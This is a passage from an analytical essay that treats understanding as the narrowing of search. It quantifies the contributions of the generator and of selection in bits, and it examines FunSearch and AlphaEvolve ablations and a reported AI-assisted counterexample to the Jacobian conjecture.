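The initial probability is how readily the idea comes to mind, and prior knowledge is how much the thinker already knows about its usefulness. An idea with an initial probability of 0.5, a usefulness of 1 and prior knowledge of 0.5 scores 0.25 on both measures, so it is partly guided and partly blind. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to fit, but not which one.

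A lucky guess and an expert's answer can both come to mind immediately and be right. Simonton's third value separates them, because only the expert knew beforehand that the answer would work. Testers can detect the same difference from outside by repeating attempts and altering problems.

Simonton's argument that creativity requires blindness is less convincing, because it follows from his formula for creativity. An idea that the thinker knew would work scores zero, however the thinker came up with it, and Simonton acknowledges that the theory can look like a tautology. His example of perfect sightedness without creativity is the quadratic formula. Someone who can use the quadratic formula has a method for a whole kind of problem, which is understanding in the working sense. Blind search may therefore be necessary for discovery without being part of understanding.

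Gabora (2013) objects to describing creative work as selection. Picasso made a series of sketches for his painting *Guernica*, and each one changed the standards by which he judged the next, so the sketches were never rival candidates for a single choice. This objection is good for painting but weaker where a fixed program scores every candidate.

### How far the generator narrows the search

A middle position is that the fewer candidates a system has to try, the more understanding it shows. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to prevent an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block considered adding this condition to the behavioural definition to exclude his table. He replied that anyone who adds it has accepted his conclusion, because the amount of search is a fact about how a system works. He also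 argued that some version of the table may qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion, and that people may not qualify if a system has to avoid it altogether. Treating the amount of search as a matter of degree avoids this dilemma because it needs no cut-off.

Suppose blind search needs an average of 10^12 tries to solve a problem and a system needs 1,000. A bit is one halving of the possibilities, and 10^12 possibilities take about 40 halvings to reduce to one. The system's generator, which proposes the candidates, has reduced 10^12 tries to 1,000, which is about 30 bits. Selection supplies the other 10 by picking out the one success in 1,000. If p₀ is the chance that a blind try succeeds and p is the chance that one of the system's tries does, then

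log₂(1/p₀) = log₂(p/p₀) + log₂(1/p),

where the first term on the right is the generator's share and the second is selection's.

| Solver | Tries needed | Generator | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guesser | 10^12 | 0 bits | 40 bits |
| The system in the example | 1,000 | 30 bits | 10 bits |
| Model that has memorised the answer | 1 | 40 bits | 0 bits |
| Blind guesser with a clicking lock | up to 120 | 33 bits | 7 bits |

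The last two rows show where the measure fails. A memorised answer gets full marks on one problem, so a tester has to average over problems the model has not seen. The lock has 12 dials with ten positions each, and each dial clicks at the right position. Someone who knows nothing about the combination can open it within 120 tries by turning the dials one at a time. The clicks supply the information, but the formula attributes 33 bits to the generator. The formula works for independent tries with a yes-or-no result, but misleads when partial success guides the next try.

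It also requires a defined search space and a known success rate for blind search. These are easy to state for a lock but not for a computer program. In the earlier example of random typing, a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would get credit for about 520 of 535 bits, mostly for matching the general form of programs. If the baseline is a better-informed guesser, the credit can be negative, as it would be for the Pythia models that did worse on MATH than a list of common answers.

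François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, proposed a related measure in 2019. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before. Block's table would score very badly, because all its skill is built in. Chollet's definition depends on how the generator got its knowledge, which a count of tries ignores.

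Chollet's definition is harder to apply to a language model, because a tester would have to measure what the model learned from trillions of words. It also describes something other than understanding in the working sense. A student who took ten years to learn algebra may use the same methods as one who took a year, although the faster learner would rank higher under his definition.

### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

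FunSearch is a good case for this measure because its developers removed its parts one by one. Google DeepMind announced it in December 2023, saying it had made the first discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, each a list of n digits that are 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line when the arithmetic wraps round after 2. For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

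In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) explains how FunSearch works. People write a skeleton program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one to a set unless it would complete a line. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities. It receives two functions that scored well and writes a third, and FunSearch repeats this millions of times. Nobody tells the model what the problem is. Davis therefore finds the model's apparent mathematical understanding remarkably shallow.

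The supplement to Romera-Paredes and colleagues' *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) reports tests on the related task of finding a complete set of 3,003 vectors, which mathematicians can use to build large cap sets. A run that found such a set took about two million programs.

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system with the model Codey | 2 of 5 |
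| One earlier program in each prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One population of programs instead of several | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution, only the original prompt | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| Weaker model, StarCoder | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes, no language model | 0 of 5 |

Five runs are a small sample. If two versions were equally good and had two successes between them, the first version would have both 22% of the time. The sizes of the incomplete sets are better evidence. StarCoder's sets were large enough to improve on the previous best result for cap sets, whereas the runs with random changes stopped improving at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had also designed the random changes with FunSearch's best programs in mind, which should have helped those runs.

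With Codey, roughly one program in five million succeeded, so selection supplied about 22 bits. Random changes produced no success in ten times as many programs, which suggests that the language model supplied at least three bits more than random changes did. The difference could be much larger, since a search that has stopped improving may never succeed. But FunSearch scores incomplete sets and builds on the best programs, so that feedback explains part of the success, as with the clicking lock. Codey without evolution also failed, so the model could not succeed by repeated sampling alone.

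People also narrowed the search. On a smaller version of the task, three of five runs found a complete set, and all three sets had a symmetry that fewer than 1% of complete sets have, possibly because short programs tend to treat different positions alike. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician on the project, noticed the symmetry and restricted the search to sets that had it. FunSearch had raised a lower bound on the growth of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184 on its own, and Ellenberg's restriction helped it raise the bound to 2.2202. If narrowing a search is a sign of understanding, Ellenberg showed more understanding than the language model did.

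The 512-point cap set is a single object, which only 4 of 140 runs found. FunSearch's results on bin packing are closer to understanding in the working sense. The task is to put items of different sizes into as few bins of equal size as possible, placing each item before seeing the next. FunSearch developed its rule on lists of 5,000 items. On lists of 100,000 items with the same distribution of sizes, the rule used 0.03% more bins than the best possible packing, compared with 3.79% for a standard method. All ten runs found a rule that beat the standard methods. Selection over trials produced a method that worked on new and much longer lists, even if the language model that proposed it had no understanding of its purpose.

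AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, improves whole programs. Like FunSearch, it repeatedly varies the best programs so far and scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this process to natural selection. In its own 2025 comparison of the two systems, Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. If the problems were equally hard, this roughly thousandfold drop would mean that selection contributes about ten fewer bits and the generator about ten more. AlphaEvolve's models are stronger than FunSearch's, but they also get a description of the problem, so the gain may not come from the stronger models alone.

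Users again do some of the narrowing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A count of the candidates in the final run does not include that work.

Researchers have tested similar systems with weaker models or simpler searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that used an open model with 30 billion weights to match or slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results at packing 26 and 32 circles into a square. Google's Gemini 2.5 models did no better on those two problems but did better on three other packing problems. With 26 circles, a naive version of the search needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full version, so the full version's added complexity contributed only a little over one bit there.

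*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tested whether looking up the literature helps. On a circle-packing task with a starting score of 0.389, the system reached 2.735 in ten generations without the literature and 2.981 in four generations with it. The paper calls the gain without the literature marginal, but that gain is about 90% as large as the gain with it. The last part of the improvement may be the hardest to get.

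### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July 2026, in a post on X that Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* describes as very casual. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample. They checked the result in Isabelle, a proof checker similar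 to Lean.

A person can check it too. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so the map has no inverse. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this an extremely quick verification but thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. The determinant of a degree-seven map like this one could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which have to cancel.

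A rough count supports Tao. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has up to 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has up to 360. If each coefficient is a whole number from −12 to 12, a range wide enough to include the actual map, there are about 10^503 maps to try. Nobody knows how many of them are counterexamples, so the measure in bits cannot be calculated exactly. But selection from a billion candidates would supply only 30 bits, and a blind search of that size would succeed only if counterexamples were very common.

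Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation in which the search looks quite different. Tao starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. Fixing the scale makes this multiplication reversible near each point, though not overall. The last step is to cut the problem down to three dimensions. Apart from symmetries, there are only three kinds of cut to consider, and one of them gives the counterexample.

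Someone who starts from that idea has three cases to check instead of 10^503 maps. The example supports the view that understanding can consist in narrowing a search, because the right description of the problem eliminated nearly all the candidates. It also shows how much the number of bits depends on the description used to start the count.

Tao's explanation came after the discovery, so it is not evidence that Claude Fable reasoned in this way. The model may have tried many structured candidates and discarded nearly all of them, and the finished map would not show this. A missing explanation would not prove that the model lacked understanding either, since Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why the successful cut works.

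One counterexample also can't show that the model has a method for solving a kind of problem. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when Tao wrote. A tester could ask the model for counterexamples that aren't just this one rewritten in different coordinates, and count its attempts.
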